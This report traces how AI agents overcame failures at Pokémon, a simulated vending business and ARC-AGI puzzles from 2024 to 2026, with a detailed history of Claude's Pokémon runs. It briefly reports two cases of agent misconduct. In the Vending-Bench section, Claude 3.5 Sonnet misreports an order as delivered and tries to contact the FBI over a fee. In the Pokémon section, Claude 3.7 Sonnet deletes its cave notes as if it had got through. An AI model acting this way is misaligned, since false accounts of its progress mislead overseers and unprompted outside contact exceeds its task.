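# How fast AI agents overcame their failures at Pokémon, shop-keeping and visual puzzles, 2024 to 2026

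## The three failures and how their closing can be measured

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, that works towards a goal by repeatedly using tools or controls and seeing the result of each action. In 2024 and 2025, researchers and hobbyists gave agents tasks that most people find easy. The agents got lost in a children's Pokémon game, mismanaged a simulated vending machine and failed puzzles made of coloured squares. By late 2026, many of these failures had disappeared. People disagree about why this happened so quickly and whether the speed helps predict what AI will do next.

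The failures became well known because models from the same few companies were succeeding at much harder tasks. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that it scored 35 points out of 42 within the 4.5 hours that students get. About 8% of contestants earn a gold medal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also announced five solutions, though Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that the companies' medals were unofficial. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that two months later Gemini solved 10 of 12 problems at the finals of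 the main university programming contest, enough for second place among 139 teams. OpenAI's models solved all 12, according to *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025).

The contrast is real but less direct than it sounds, because the medal and the failures belonged to different systems. For the olympiad, Google DeepMind had given its model extra training, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and hints on how to approach the contest. The agents that got lost in caves or ran out of stock were ordinary public models, some of them released months earlier. The record still shows that AI had become much better at short, well-defined problems than at long or unfamiliar ones.

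### Three easy tasks

*Pokémon Red* is a 1990s Game Boy game in which the player explores towns, forests and caves, catching creatures and training them to fight. To complete the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders, then four elite trainers and a champion. This requires remembering where one has been and trying something else when a plan fails, but not quick reflexes. David Hershey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began testing Claude on the game in mid-2024, and Anthropic later streamed the attempts to the public. He told Engadget, in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*, that in the early days it was an achievement for Claude to leave the hero's house and find the professor who starts the story. By early 2025 Claude got much further, but it could still spend days in one forest.

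*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots and a daily fee of $2. The model finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, waits for the delivery, instructs a helper program to fill the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, product variety, season and weather. The score is net worth at the end, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price. Each task is simple, but over hundreds of rounds every model had runs that failed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the fee.

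The grid puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests run by the organisation ARC Prize. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that every closed outline gets a yellow filling, or that a loose shape slides until it meets a wall. The third version replaces the still pictures with unfamiliar interactive environments, in which the agent has to act to find out how things work. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this as a move from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly.

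### What surrounds the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that supplies inputs, tools, notes and controls, and it can matter a great deal. Hershey's harness added an overlay to the Pokémon screen and let Claude read the game's memory, because Claude often misread the pixel art. *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on the same game, describes a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map. The labels helped immediately, but only a little. The model stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center but still had trouble walking through the door.

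A *step* is one round of reading the input, reasoning and acting. A step may include one button press or many, so a game finished in 10,000 steps in one harness may have taken more button presses than a game finished in 30,000 steps in another.

The *context window* is the limited amount of text and images that a model can consider at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of their experiments, Backlund and Petersson passed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and provided databases where it could store anything older. They found no clear link between when a run went wrong and when the context window filled up, although a short memory would seem the obvious explanation for forgotten orders.

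*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had one OpenAI model draw a pelican on a bicycle at three settings. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" and 89 cents at "max". ARC Prize plots scores against cost for the same model at several settings, and the curves typically flatten as effort rises. A score is therefore hard to compare with others unless its effort setting is given. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mostly quotes each model's score at its highest available effort, which measures the best a buyer can get and is less informative about everyday use.

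A *held-out test* keeps its questions private so that models cannot train on them. Pokémon is public, and Claude already knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which to fight them, so a model that finishes the game may be partly remembering it. Once models do well on a test, its makers often publish a harder *successor test*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which the shop now runs for a full simulated year, with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. *Consistency* means being right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a task.

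### The models and their dates

A *model generation* is one public release in a developer's series. The table lists the ones that matter most for the three tasks. Most dates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and they match Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for every Claude model in the table that both sources cover. The dates of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's notes, GPT-6 Astra's from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's from Willison, and Fable 5.2's from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

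| Period | Anthropic: Claude | OpenAI: GPT and o-series | Google: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June; upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October | o1, 17 December | |
| January to June 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February; Opus 4, 22 May | o3-mini, 31 January; o3, 16 April | 2.5 Pro (first preview), 25 March |
| July to December 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 August; Sonnet 4.5, 29 September; Opus 4.5, 24 November | GPT-5, 7 August; GPT-5.1, 13 November; GPT-5.2, 11 December | 3 Pro, 18 November |
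| January to June 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February; Sonnet 4.6, 17 February; Opus 4.7, 16 April; Opus 4.8, 28 May; Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.4, 5 March; GPT-5.5, 23 April | 3.1 Pro, 19 February |
| July to November 2026 | Opus 5, 24 July; Fable 5.1, 1 September; Fable 5.2, 9 November | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September; GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Gemini 4 series, by November |

Release dates are an imprecise measure of how quickly models improved. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until almost four months later, so the apparent speed of a result from the announcement depends on which date is used. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it on 1 July. Generations also differ in length, so "two generations later" could mean a few months or most of a year. Eight months separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.7 Sonnet, but only ten weeks separate Opus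 4.6 from Opus 4.7.

### Two measures of closing

*Time to first success* is the time between the first well-documented failure at a task and the first success under stated conditions. It suits tasks with a clear finish, such as a game with a final opponent. It is easy to understand, which is probably why headlines often use it. It doesn't measure how close the failed attempts came or whether anybody could repeat the success.

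The *share of the gap closed* compares a model's progress with the distance it had to go:

(s − s₀) / (h − s₀)

Here s is the model's score, s₀ is the starting score, and h is the *human reference*, the measured or estimated human score used for comparison. A value of 0 means no progress, and 1 means the model has matched the human reference. The value can exceed 1.

In an invented game with 28 rooms, ordinary players clear 20 and experts clear all 28. The first model averages 4 rooms in January, and a second averages 16 in July. The following January, a third model clears 20 rooms in one lucky run but averages only 15. Somebody then gives the first two models a map.

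| Invented case | Average rooms cleared | Share closed, ordinary players (h = 20) | Share closed, experts (h = 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, January | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model, July | 16 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Third model, next January | 15 (best run 20) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| First model with a map | 12 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Second model with a map | 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The second model closed (16 − 4) / (20 − 4), or 0.75, of the gap. If success means matching ordinary players in at least one run, the second model has not succeeded, and the third succeeds twelve months after the first failure. Yet the third model closed slightly less of the gap than the second. Success depends on a model's best run and the share of the gap closed depends on its average, so an erratic model can succeed while closing less of the gap than its predecessor.

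The map closes half the gap between the first model and ordinary players without any change to the model, and it brings the first success forward from twelve months to six. Something similar happened in a real game. GamesRadar+'s *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 813 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly the same game as *Red*, and 406.5 hours to finish it again after the stream's creator made some tweaks. The faster time did not come from a better model.

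Changing the human reference has as large an effect. When the reference is experts, the second model's share drops from 0.75 to 0.50, and no model in the example has succeeded yet. Real human references can be based on little data. Vending-Bench uses one person, new to the task, who worked at it for five hours and ended with $844.

Measured progress also depends on the choice of score, as Backlund and Petersson's figures show. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an average net worth of $335, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. Claude's lead over GPT-4o was 3.7 times the human's lead. But GPT-4o's worst run ended at $266 and Claude's at $476, and by that score Claude's lead was only 0.36 times the human's. The second comparison is a little unfair, because each model had five chances to do badly and the human had one. Even so, the first vending-machine failures were mainly failures of consistency,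 which an average conceals.

### Transient gap or persistent limit

A failure is a *transient engineering gap* if developers can remove it through the ordinary work of building the next model or a better general-purpose harness, including more training, sharper vision, a longer context window and better note-taking. A failure is a *persistent limit* if models of the same basic design continue to lack the underlying ability, however well they do on a particular test, so that removing it would take a different design or a different way of learning. The border is not sharp, since designs also change a little between releases. One task can involve both kinds of failure. For example, an agent might get lost in a cave partly because it misreads the screen and partly because it cannot learn from having been there before.

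Both views have defenders. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper that sets the bar at learning a new game from scratch about as fast as a skilled human, perhaps in tens of hours. The paper argues that language models have no mechanism for building up and refining knowledge over a long stretch of play, and that a remedy would probably need new architectures. The essay *on getting unstuck* describes Claude's eventual success at Pokémon as gradual, with no moment of breakthrough. Memory, spatial reasoning and the avoidance of tunnel vision all improved together until Claude was just good enough. The essay attributes most of this success to better models and some to the harness. In 2025, Hershey thought that a tiny set of extra skills might be enough to beat the game, or that the next model might need things he did not yet understand.

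The two views predict different results for later models. If a failure is a transient gap, each new model should do better in an unchanged harness and need less help. The gains should carry over to held-out tests and to games that nobody prepared the model for, and consistency should rise along with the best scores. If the failure is a persistent limit, scores on a well-known test may still rise, because developers can train for it or add help. But the same failure should return on each unfamiliar task and take new, task-specific work to overcome.

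A first success fits both predictions, so it can't decide between them. A low score on a new successor test can't either, because test-makers design successors to be hard for the models available at the time. The informative evidence is how the next few generations of models do on that test without special help. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply, and OpenAI reported 99.9% in *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026.

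Another way to tell a transient gap from a persistent limit is to give the agent the knowledge it seems to lack. For the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all the advice that an experienced player could think of. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, out of 21, than they had when taking their own notes over ten playthroughs, and stayed well below the expert's 20, so missing knowledge was evidently not the only problem. The models that followed in the second half of 2026 should use the same guide much better if the remaining problem is a transient gap, and nearly as badly as these three if it is a persistent limit.

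## Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red, model by model

ClaudePlaysPokemon, the public stream that Hershey runs, is the longest record of successive models attempting the same game. It opened in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. Most models got one long run. Hershey changed the harness between runs, and the later runs typically ended when a newer model came out, regardless of progress. The stream shows in detail what went wrong for each model, but without controlled comparisons it can't show how much of the improvement came from any single change.

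Much of the detail comes from Julian Bradshaw and a friend, who watched the stream for more than a year. Bradshaw wrote *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* in April 2025. In December he published *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, which was mostly the friend's work. The two kept following the runs until Claude won. They are enthusiasts reporting what they saw, and other viewers dispute some of their account.

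### What Claude sees, presses and writes down

The harness runs a loop. At each step, Claude receives a screenshot overlaid with a coordinate grid, along with data from the game's memory, including the current location. Claude then writes a short piece of reasoning and calls a tool. ZenML's *Building and Deploying a Pokemon-Playing LLM Agent at Anthropic*, a summary of a podcast interview with Hershey, lists three tools. One presses the Game Boy's buttons, another, the navigator, walks the character to a spot Claude picks on the screen, and the third edits Claude's notes.

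Claude then gets a new screenshot. As Engadget explained, it doesn't see the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a tree. The navigator can only move the character to places already on the screen, so Claude still has to work out how to get around a long wall.

In early 2025 the harness condensed the recent history into a summary about every 30 actions. Anything older survived only in the summaries and in Claude's notes. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new memories and has to keep a written record of their life. Claude could repeat a difficult route without trouble if it had a good note, but a false note could delay it for days. For a time, a second copy of Claude, called the critic, also reviewed the first copy's play and tried to get it out of loops.

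| Model | Furthest point | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | The starting house | Finding the door |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The second town, after 14,000 steps | Poor notes and little sense of direction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges, after about 35,000 steps in Anthropic's own test | Mt. Moon, then the Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three badges | The Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym |
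| Claude Opus 4.5 | Victory Road, with about 230,000 steps played in all | Silph Co., the Cinnabar Mansion, then floor switches |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, after about 30,000 steps | Floor switches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of the game, May 2026 | Spatial reasoning in the boulder puzzles |

### From the bedroom to the third badge

Hershey told The Information in February 2025 that Claude 3.0 Sonnet couldn't get the game going. It never left the house where the story begins. The exit is easy to miss because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. One viewer remembered getting stuck there at age eight or nine, and the makers of the remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, made the carpet stick out more.

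The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered around. The upgraded version of October 2024 got its first Pokémon and went somewhat further. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that 14,000 steps into one of these runs, 3.5 Sonnet had filled 31 files with notes, mostly on what characters had told it. Two of the files were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model to make sustained progress. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced Pokémon as a kind of benchmark, reported that the model beat three gym leaders. This took 35,000 actions, which Bradshaw estimated to be about 140 hours of play. The usual human figure for the whole game is about 26 hours, but it comes from players who logged their time on a website after finishing, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

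3.7 Sonnet looked worse on the stream. One run ended after Claude had filled its notes with false statements and kept searching the southern wall of a single city. In another run, Claude took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels. In a third, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, and then deleted its notes on the cave as if it had got through. It left the area after 69 hours, once the critic had pointed out that it was going in circles. By April 2025, one run had reached about 215,000 actions, and Claude had been stuck for almost 100,000 of them.

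Claude then made no further progress for nine months. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic advertised in May 2025 as much better at keeping notes, got the same three badges. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story either, though they reached the same point faster. The obstacles were the Rocket Hideout, a maze of floor tiles that send the player spinning off in one direction, and a small tree that the player has to cut down to reach the fourth gym.

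Weak image understanding is one plausible explanation for the stall, since better notes are of little use to a model that can't tell a tree from a wall. Claude's score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, rose almost five points from the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, but only 1.5 points from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.

### Opus 4.5: through the wall, then weeks in an office block

Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, recognised doors, shops and important characters as soon as they appeared on screen. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Its reasoning referred to events from the previous 15 minutes, and it usually noticed when it was repeating itself.

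At the fourth gym, it still spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, walking around the building and trying to cut through the roof. It gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout, where it spent 9,000 steps stuck at one spot. It kept looking for an elevator on its right, but the only way forward was a pair of arrow tiles on its left. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree it needed to cut almost immediately.

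Changes to the harness had made the Hideout easier. According to an excerpt from Hershey's change log that Joshua Levine posted, the navigator no longer walked Claude onto spinning tiles by accident, and the harness took the next screenshot only after the character had stopped moving. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* judges that these changes helped without making the maze trivial. But Hershey had also removed many of the prompts he had tailored to the game, and Opus 4.5 recognised far more on the screen in the rest of the game too, so it probably got through mostly because the model was better.

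Opus 4.5 entered Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, about 29,000 steps into the run. To get through it, the player needs a key card that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 treated objects on the ground as worthless and often mistook them for people. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, walking past the card, and then picked it up on one trip for no apparent reason. The tower took just over 50,000 steps, more than the whole run up to that point.

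The Safari Zone took only 8,000, though many viewers had expected it to be the real barrier. Claude explored it systematically and wrote down what it found. It left behind a set of gold teeth, which the player trades for the ability to push boulders, but much later it followed its notes back and fetched them quickly.

Claude did worst in the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others. It never worked out what each switch did, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes and then followed those notes. It found the key there after 112,000 steps.

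By early February 2026, Opus 4.5 had played 230,000 steps, about 70% of them in Silph Co. and the mansion. It had all eight badges and was in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, where the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor. About two weeks after it reached the cave, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game.

### Opus 4.6 and 4.7: the floor switches

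Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed more than six times as many. Better notes probably explain part of the difference. After 14,000 steps, 3.5 Sonnet was in the second town and had 31 note files. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had three badges at the same point, and ten files sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its failures, such as the fact that a maze of spinning tiles leads to different places depending on where one enters.

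The model got stuck in Victory Road. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had far more possible positions, and the model's reasoning began to include doubts about whether there was a switch at all. It remained stuck until Opus 4.7 replaced it in April.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, about when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected. That was fifteen months after the stream opened and almost two years after Hershey's first tests. It could see the switches, and it kept good notes on the boulder puzzles. It solved some of them several times when it didn't need to, but did so efficiently. It learned to avoid fights by walking around trainers, whereas earlier models had treated these fights as random events. After losing a close final battle to the rival, it bought healing items before going back, while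 Opus 4.5 had rarely prepared for anything beyond its next goal.

Opus 4.7 was more willing to drop a failing plan, which helped inside puzzles but also led it to walk out of caves it could have finished. It left one dark tunnel to get the ability to light up caves, although the harness already marked every walkable tile. Viewers thought it would have done better to carry on.

### Vision or reasoning?

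Bradshaw and his co-author blamed the Victory Road failure on poor vision, saying that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the switches but Opus 4.7 could. Another regular viewer disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different but usually took it for an item and ignored it, or dismissed it as decoration. It occasionally guessed that the tile was a switch, and once wrote down what a switch looks like. That note helped with the puzzles that followed, until Opus 4.6 deleted it while tidying its files. It hardly ever looked for the odd tile before it started pushing boulders. The viewer called this mainly a failure of reasoning and strategy, with some loss of visual memory.

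The second account is more specific, and other episodes support it. Opus 4.5 walked past the tree at the fourth gym while looking for an open path, then recognised the same tree minutes later on its way back. Since its eyesight can't have changed in those minutes, the difference was what it was looking for. Opus 4.7 needed nearly a day on one puzzle, even though its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, because it was slow to conclude that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

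But sharper vision clearly mattered too. A model that recognises a switch at a glance doesn't need a strategy for finding it, so better vision can hide a weakness in reasoning. Running Opus 4.6 again with a text label on each switch would separate the effects of vision and reasoning. If it then solved the puzzles, recognising the switches had been the main problem.

### Fewer steps, perhaps more presses

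The step counts suggest a steep improvement, but the size of a step changed. Early in the stream Claude typically reasoned for a paragraph and then pressed one button, or a few. Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue much longer sequences, and he also let it press A several times in one step to get through dialogue and menus. The total number of presses is

presses = steps × average presses per step

Fewer steps mean fewer button presses only if presses per step grow by a smaller factor than steps shrink. For example, if one model finishes a stretch of the game in 30,000 steps with two presses each, and its successor takes 20,000 steps with four presses each, the successor has used a third fewer steps but a third more presses (80,000 against 60,000). One viewer who worked with the raw step data suspected that Opus 4.7 took fewer steps than Opus 4.6 but no fewer presses.

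Models also differ in how many buttons they press at a time when the harness stays the same. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze built a minimal harness for *FireRed* and prompted models for one to five presses at a time. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.3, while Claude Opus 4.8 never chose more than three in earlier informal runs. A small open model pressed a single button 60% of the time.

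Steps show roughly how much reasoning a model needed, which is what costs money, while presses show how directly it moved through the game. Neither is a good measure of time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 220 steps an hour in the stream's first days, and Opus 4.5 took at most 160. The longer sequences of presses may also have helped Opus 4.7 more than they would have helped earlier models, which might have made mistakes faster with them.

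Players can do several of the game's middle sections in any order, and Opus 4.7 switched between them more than earlier models did. A chart that puts the milestones in one fixed order therefore also makes Opus 4.7's progress look smoother than it was.

Counting badges avoids these problems but is too coarse. If the start is zero badges and the human reference is eight, 3.7 Sonnet closed 0.375 of the gap, Opus 4 added nothing, and Opus 4.5 closed the rest. By that measure Opus 4.6 and 4.7 made no progress, although one was several times faster and the other won the game.

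### What else changed between runs

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one that enlarges part of the screen and one that stores screenshots for later. He presumably added the zoom because of the invisible switches, but Opus 4.7 saw them without it and made little use of it in Victory Road. The stored screenshots helped occasionally, for example when Claude had walked past a Pokémon Center and later identified it from a saved one. Pressing A repeatedly may have mattered more, because it let Claude run away from random fights using less of the context window, which left more for the boulders.

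Over the same period, Hershey removed other aids, including the critic, hints about how to read the graphics, and much of the general advice in the prompt. He also dropped limits on notes and button presses that were meant to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 thus had more tools than its predecessors but less guidance. Nobody has rerun the older models in the newer harness, so the net effect is unknown, and Opus 4.7's win can't be attributed simply to a more helpful harness.

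Luck played some part in Opus 4.7's run. The move Dig lets the player escape from a cave at any time. Earlier Claude models had used it when stuck, which reset the puzzles they were halfway through. Opus 4.7 had a full team in which no Pokémon could learn Dig, and it later threw away the item that teaches it to make room. One viewer thought that digging out of Victory Road would only have wasted time, since Claude could repeat its solutions from notes. A model that solved the puzzles by trial and error would have lost much more.

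Besides the gym leaders, the Claude models remembered roughly where cave exits and important items were. qingze found that this knowledge is hard to suppress. The prompt told Fable 5, which according to Anthropic had finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone, to trust only the screen and its own notes. Yet at turn 78 its reasoning named the Pokémon that its rival was about to choose.

However, memorised walkthroughs are a weak explanation for the improvement from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also knew the plot but still got lost, and the models seem to remember little about how to solve individual puzzles. Sometimes their knowledge of Pokémon caused mistakes. In later games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. The Center in Cerulean City has a blue roof, so every Claude at first mistook it for the shop. Some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7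 on the game. There is no evidence that it did, and if Anthropic had been willing to, it would probably have started during the nine months when its models were stuck.

The most serious weakness is the small number of runs. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, perhaps a year of play, by which time there would be new models. A single event can change a run's result. If Opus 4.5 had picked up the key card on its first tour of Silph Co., its total would have been almost 50,000 steps lower with no change in its ability. The runs also had unequal time to finish. Opus 4.5 had about two weeks in Victory Road before its replacement arrived, and Opus 4.6 had much longer. After Opus 4.5 had taken 230,000 steps, one observer still expected it to win given unlimited time.

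### Small gains in a long chain

Bradshaw's co-author thought Opus 4.7 was somewhat smarter than Opus 4.6, and in places no better, but not a breakthrough. Small improvements had added up until the model won the game. This view fits the detailed record, in which Opus 4.7 still walked into objects and mistook a door for a conveyor belt, and *on getting unstuck* reaches a similar conclusion.

The models improved gradually but the win came suddenly, because the game is a series of obstacles and a model can get only as far as the first one it can't pass. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all improved without getting past the Hideout, so the stream showed almost no progress for nine months. Then Opus 4.5 cleared the Hideout and collected five more badges. The date of the win depended just as much on the game's artwork. If the switches in Victory Road had been easier to recognise, Opus 4.6 might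 have finished before Opus 4.7 came out, and the first win would have come a month or more earlier with no change in any model.

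## Pokémon runs by other models and the help they were given

Claude was late to finish a Pokémon game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, when Claude had three badges, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed *Red* that August. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 later models from both companies had finished *Crystal* and *Emerald*, two newer games in the series. The people behind the runs gave their models very different amounts of help, so these dates don't show that Google was a year ahead of Anthropic.

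| Model | Game | Date | Time or steps | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Blue* | May 2025 | 813 hours, then 406.5 hours in a second run | Object positions and walkable tiles, a pathfinding agent, code execution, notepad, map markers |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | August 2025 | 6,470 steps | Location, party, money and tile colours, a map the model builds itself, goal list, notepad |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | Late 2025 | Unclear (173 hours for a game that Karten and colleagues don't name) | Probably less game data than for *Blue* |
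| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game data |
| Jev | *Red* | September 2026 | 37 hours 40 minutes | Game memory, route-finding, a written guide, coaching by Claude Opus 5 |
| Human players | *Red* | | About 26 hours | Whatever guides they chose to use |

Karten and colleagues also report that average players take 1 hour 22 minutes to beat the first gym leader in *Emerald*, while a top speedrunner takes 18 minutes.

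### Hours and steps

The Claude, Gemini and GPT streams all paused the game while the model reasoned. Gemini's 406.5 hours therefore include all the time it spent producing text, whereas human playing times include no such pauses. Faster servers would have shortened the run without changing how Gemini played.

Step counts exclude time spent waiting, but one step may include one button press or many. GPT-5 took 6,470 steps to finish the whole game, while Claude Opus 4.6 needed 30,000 to reach Victory Road. These numbers don't show how much more efficient GPT-5 was because, as Karten and colleagues point out, the projects count "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions.

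Comparing two models from the same developer is somewhat safer. Popverse reported that o3, OpenAI's earlier model, had three badges after almost 150 hours of *Red*. GPT-5 later finished in about half the time its predecessor took, according to the headline of a TechRadar article that Karten and colleagues cite. If the harness stayed roughly the same, most of that gain came from the model.

### How the help works

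*Map data* helps make up for the models' poor vision, their worst early weakness. The game's memory records what stands on each tile and whether the character can walk there. A harness can read these values and print them in the prompt or over the screenshot, so the model doesn't have to tell a path from a wall by looking. In mid-2025, Claude's harness supplied the walkable tiles, while Gemini's also supplied the positions of objects and the properties of tiles. That difference could matter a lot. For example, a harness that listed the floor switches in Victory Road might have got Opus 4.6 past them.

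*Pathfinding code* turns a destination into button presses. The usual method, A*, treats the map as a grid. For each tile it considers, it adds the moves needed to reach that tile to an estimate of the moves remaining, and it explores the tile with the lowest total first. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the first complete route it finds is a shortest one. If the code searches a map of the whole cave, which Claude's navigator does not, the model also doesn't have to remember how the screens fit together.

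*Sub-agents* are separate copies of a model that start with their own instructions and an empty context window. The harness built by Karten and colleagues has sub-agents for battles, gym puzzles, checking whether an objective is complete and reviewing recent decisions. A central agent keeps the overall plan and calls them when needed. A puzzle sub-agent has the advantage of starting without a long history of failed attempts. It also helps that its instructions state that there is a puzzle to solve, which Opus 4.6 had doubted.

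*Written guides* replace planning by listing where to go, whom to talk to and what to collect, so the model only has to carry out the next instruction. One team in an *Emerald* competition wrote a guidebook that recommended a starting Pokémon suited to the first gym. It also supplied pictures of destinations, because an important building can look much like any other.

People often add help to save money. *Research Notes* describes not wanting to spend about $1,500 on 50,000 steps just to get Claude through Mt. Moon. It considers adding a "Navigation Claude" that would receive a map and a goal and only give directions, and admits that this is a lot of spoon-feeding.

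Descriptions of the help can also mislead. qingze examined nine well-known open-source harnesses and found that some read coordinates from the game's memory every turn, though they were advertised as using only the screen. One never sent the screenshot to the model. Only one harness gave the model screenshots and no other information, and it stopped after 100 turns because it had no way to store memories.

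The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that an independent developer gave Gemini "significant technical support". According to Karten and colleagues, the main streams later supplied less extra information, and Gemini went on to finish *Crystal*. They don't list the help given for each win, but Gemini 3 Pro probably won with less than its predecessor had. A win with less help is better evidence of an improved model than a faster win in an unknown harness.

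### Jev, with almost everything supplied

In September 2026, a system called Jev finished *Red* in 37 hours 40 minutes, less than a tenth of Gemini's better time, at a cost of $1.65. Jev, which is not a language model, receives a list of options and assigns odds to each, so it can only choose between moves that something else has already worked out.

The harness read the game's memory, found the routes and followed a written guide. Without this help, Jev couldn't leave the first town. Mathiesen writes on the project's own page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". His company, Frigade, sells software that shows users what to do next, so he has a commercial reason to stress the guide. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 coached Jev through its dead ends. The $1.65 presumably covers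 Jev's decisions but not the coaching.

Jev's run succeeded at making quick, cheap choices, but it provides very little evidence of progress in navigation or planning, because the harness did most of both. In the extreme case, a harness could finish the game without a model by replaying a recorded list of button presses.

### Fable 5, with screenshots alone

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had beaten *FireRed*, the remake of *Red*, "with a minimal, vision-only harness". Fable 5 saw raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. Anthropic added that earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with helpful tools. It published a time-lapse video of the run but not the code, the cost, or the number of steps or attempts.

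qingze tried to replicate the result in July with a harness of about 800 lines of code. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes. It had one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the recent history with a summary that the model wrote. Anthropic's description left many details open, and qingze usually chose the harder option. The game was also a Chinese fan translation.

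Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, about forty times the price of Jev's whole game. When the run ended at 2,000 turns, the model had three Pokémon and was on its way to Mt. Moon. It still walked into walls that it should have remembered. But when it failed to climb a ledge, it searched for a gap, wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and never had trouble with one again.

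This supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, which is much easier than the later caves and mazes. qingze guessed that a full run would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum in dollars. That estimate is loose. It compares the 19 minutes that the in-game clock advanced during the run with the 25 hours of a human playthrough. Taken literally, this gives

2,000 × (25 × 60) / 19 ≈ 158,000 turns

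and about $5,800 at the run's average price. The clock also suggests that the game stood still for most of the session, which lasted 6 hours 45 minutes, although qingze describes it as running in real time.

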